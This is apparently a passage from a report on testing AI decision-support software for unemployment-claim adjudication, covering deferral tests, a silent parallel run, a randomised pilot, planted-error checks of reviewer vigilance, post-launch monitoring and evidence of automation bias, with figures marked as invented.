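To test deferral, the agency uses the 50 incomplete files that the experts set aside and 150 complete files from which it has removed one to four necessary facts. Half of the 150 lack only one fact, because those gaps are the hardest to notice. In the Colorado question set, Afane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified 70% of the cases with four facts missing as incomplete, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified only 7% of those with one missing. The agency's software identifies 138 of the 150 altered files but only 40 of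 the 50 real ones, where the gap is often a vague answer rather than a blank. It passes with an overall rate of 89% (interval 84% to 93%).

Some faults should almost never occur, such as a recommendation that cites a fact nobody stated. If 5% of recommendations contained an invented fact, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A sample of 59 with no invented facts therefore supports a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes a sample of 299 with none. The agency checks 299 recommendations and finds no invented facts. If it had found one, it would have needed a sample of 473 with no more than one to support the same claim.

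### Running silently beside staff

For twelve weeks, the software processes new claims while staff decide them as usual, and no adjudicator sees the software's output. This can reveal problems that don't show up in closed files, such as documents that arrive late or a data feed that drops an employer's reply. Ho and colleagues recommend this kind of parallel testing because a tool that does well in isolation may still do worse than the staff it would assist.

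The software defers on 500 of the 6,000 claims and recommends a result on the other 5,500. Its result differs from the staff's on 660 of those, or 12%. The experts examine randomly drawn claims until they have agreed on the right answer for 200 claims where the two results differ and 200 where they match. Where the results differ, the software is wrong 96 times and staff 104 times. Where they match, both are wrong 8 times.

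When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. The software is 0.5 points better (12% × (48% − 52%)), with an interval from 2.1 points better to 1.2 points worse, so it passes again.

Cases where the software and staff agreed on a wrong recommendation also count toward the overall error rate. These shared errors make up 3.5% of all recommendations (88% × 4%), which brings the software's total to 9.3% and the staff's to 9.8%. If the experts had examined only the disagreements, they would have missed more than a third of the software's errors.

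### The randomised pilot

In the pilot, adjudicators see the recommendations and their decisions take effect. As in the Colorado trial, each adjudicator alternates between weeks with and without the software. Magesh and colleagues chose that design because adjudicators differed so much that comparing separate groups would have required too many people. The claims that adjudicators decide unaided form the no-software group.

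The software also runs on claims in the no-software group, but adjudicators can't see the result. The pilot excludes claims on which the software defers, so every claim in both groups has a recommendation. Later, the agency can check how often unaided adjudicators made the same mistakes as the software.

The number of claims needed in each group depends on the margin, *d*, and the expected error rate, *p*, which here is 10%:

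*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval. The 0.84 gives the pilot an 80% chance of passing if the two groups are in fact equally accurate.

| Margin | Extra wrong decisions a year at that margin (invented caseload) | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,300 | 565 |
| 3 points | 780 | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 520 | 3,528 |
| 1 point | 260 | 14,112 |

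A 3-point margin requires about 3,800 claims in total, allowing for those on which the experts disagree. The experts' time would cost roughly $150,000 at $40 an hour, and a 2-point margin would more than double that. The formula treats every claim as independent, although decisions by the same adjudicator tend to resemble each other. Magesh and colleagues adjusted for this. The intervals given here are not adjusted, and adjusted intervals would probably be somewhat wider.

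The experts re-decide every pilot claim within ten days, while the claimant can still appeal, and the agency corrects the mistakes they find in both groups. Ho and colleagues want the law to exempt small pilots with a reliable fallback from full pre-launch evaluation, because agencies might otherwise stick with manual systems that are failing to avoid the paperwork. This plan takes most of a year, which is a drawback if claimants are already waiting months. Even so, the agency should first ask the Labor Department whether recommendations are allowed at all, because the 2021 letter reserves analysis of the facts for merit staff.

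### Planting errors without harming claimants

During the pilot, the agency adds 100 closed claims with wrong recommendations to the queue. It changes the names and dates and gives each claim to an adjudicator who did not handle the original. A hidden marker prevents the computer system from sending letters, changing payments or charging an employer, and a second person checks the planted cases every evening. If a planted case triggers any of these actions despite the marker, the agency stops the test. The telephone number on the file reaches a colleague who answers as the claimant. The agency also lowers the adjudicators' targets to allow for the added cases, so that real claimants don't wait longer.

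Checklists increasingly recommend such tests. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly inserting anomalies where they won't affect anyone, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond.

The result depends on which errors the agency plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may have the same weakness, since a missing explanation, unlike a wrong date, is not visible on the page. The agency therefore plants copies of errors that the software made during the silent run. In 40 of the planted cases the recommendation leaves out a fact that helps the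 losing side, in 30 it applies the wrong rule, and in 30 it misstates a fact.

Suppose reviewers catch 88 of the 100. The 95% Wilson interval is about 80% to 93%, so the agency could claim a catch rate of at least 80%, but not 85%. To show a rate above 60%, reviewers must catch at least 70.

Airports have long used a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how a computer inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Airports use the results to measure performance, but the planted images may also improve it by making targets more common. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, such as in 2% of images instead of 50%.

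Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a rare letter on a screen. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones, apparently because targets then seemed more common. The benefit was largest for the letter planted most often. Reading a claim file is very different from scanning a screen for a letter, but the finding suggests that planted errors may also affect how reviewers work. The planted cases in this pilot raise the share of wrong recommendations from about 9% to 14%, which may make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. They may also train reviewers to notice only the kinds of error the agency plants.

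People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall. The agency shouldn't deceive its staff, so it tells them that it plants errors during the year, but not when. It also compares how long staff spend on each file, and how many documents they open, in test weeks and ordinary weeks. If they take twice as long in test weeks, the catch rate overstates how well they catch errors in ordinary weeks.

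### Testing notices and the route to a person

The agency gives 100 former claimants a notice from the pilot with the names removed. It asks them which fact decided the claim and what evidence could change the result. Ninety-one answer both questions correctly, and the confidence interval of 84% to 95% is above the agency's 80% minimum. The agency also compares the notice with the reason the adjudicator recorded, because a clear notice that gives the wrong reason could lead a claimant to appeal on the wrong point.

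To test whether claimants can reach a person, staff pose as claimants who believe they were wrongly refused benefits. They make 59 attempts by telephone and online, at random times and in several languages, using test accounts. An attempt succeeds if someone with authority to change the determination looks at the case within two working days. All 59 succeed, which supports a failure rate below 5%. If one had failed, the agency would have had to fix the cause and make 59 new attempts.

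### Monitoring after launch

If the pilot succeeds, the experts continue to examine 100 random determinations a month, and finding 16 or more wrong triggers an alarm. If the error rate stayed at 9%, this would happen in only about one month in 60. If the rate doubled, it would happen in about three months out of four. But if the rate rose to 12%, it would happen in only one month in seven, so the agency also tracks the total number of errors over the past year, which estimates the error rate to within about two percentage points.

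Such sampling finds mistakes only after they have affected someone, and the EDPS (2025) warns that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. The agency checks more claims after a software update or a change in the law, and whenever complaints suggest a problem with a particular kind of case. It also repeats the closed-case and planted-error tests after each major update, because an update can make the reviewers' training outdated.

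The agency permanently reserves one claim in twenty for adjudicators to decide without the software. This keeps the human baseline current and gives adjudicators practice in deciding alone, in case the agency has to switch the software off. When the alarm sounds, the agency removes the software's recommendations from adjudicators' screens the same day. The EDPS checklist recommends that staff who suspect a systemic fault also be able to halt the system without risking reprisals.

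### The software passes and the review fails

The pilot ends with 1,570 claims in each group for which the experts agree on the answer.

| Test | Threshold (invented) | Result (invented), with 95% interval | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's accuracy on live claims | No more than 3 points worse than staff | 0.5 points better (2.1 better to 1.2 worse) | Pass |
| Final decisions in the pilot | No more than 3 points worse than unaided staff | 1.3 points better (3.3 better to 0.7 worse) | Pass |
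| Right recommendations that reviewers spoiled | At most 2% | 1.0% (0.6% to 1.6%) | Pass |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | At least 60% | 41% (32% to 51%) | **Fail** |

Adjudicators caught 22 of the 30 misstated facts, 13 of the 30 wrong rules and 6 of the 40 omissions, or 41% overall. They corrected only 18% of the software's own errors, or 26 of the 146 recommendations that the experts judged wrong. They also changed 14 correct recommendations to wrong decisions, so the 1,570 reviews reduced the number of wrong decisions only from 146 to 134.

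The no-software group shows that adjudicators could have caught more of the software's errors. The hidden recommendations were wrong on 148 of that group's claims, and adjudicators decided 92 of those (62%) correctly. This is strong evidence of automation bias. But unaided adjudicators also made 98 mistakes on claims where the software was right, compared with 14 in the group that saw its recommendations. The recommendations prevented slightly more mistakes than they caused, which is why the final decisions passed even though the review failed.

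The agency's managers will be tempted to launch anyway. They will have a serious argument, but it depends on the software staying as accurate as it was in the pilot. Final decisions in the pilot were at least as accurate as before, and the median time to read a file and decide fell from 38 minutes to 11, which would save about 10,700 staff hours a year. Claimants would also get their money sooner. But if a faulty update made 25% of the software's recommendations wrong, reviewers this passive would let about 21% of final decisions go out wrong, compared with about 11% for reviewers who caught 60% of errors. If it launched, the agency would also be telling claimants and the Labor Department that an adjudicator had decided each claim, when the adjudicator had usually accepted whatever the software proposed.

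The agency should therefore have adjudicators decide without seeing recommendations again, and publish the results. Asking staff to be more careful and repeating the same test would not address the cause. Removing the adjudicators because they add little would be worse, since decisions about disputed separations often depend on whom to believe.

A better response is to have the adjudicator record a result and the main reason for it before seeing the recommendation. The EDPS (2025) describes a similar practice in radiology, where clinicians make an initial judgment before they see the system's. If the adjudicator and the software disagree, a second adjudicator decides. In the silent run, adjudicators and the software disagreed on 12% of claims and were both wrong on 3.5%. If the second adjudicator settled three-quarters of the disagreements correctly, about 6.5% of final decisions would be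 wrong, compared with 8.5% in the pilot and 9.8% without the software.

That estimate assumes adjudicators will still read the file properly when they know the software will check them, so the new arrangement needs its own pilot with new planted errors. The arrangement would also save almost no time, because an adjudicator would still decide every claim unaided and a colleague would have to look at about 2,900 of them a year. If the agency wanted the software mainly for speed, it should test whether giving adjudicators a timeline of each dispute, without a recommendation, shortens the work without lowering the share of timeline mistakes they catch.
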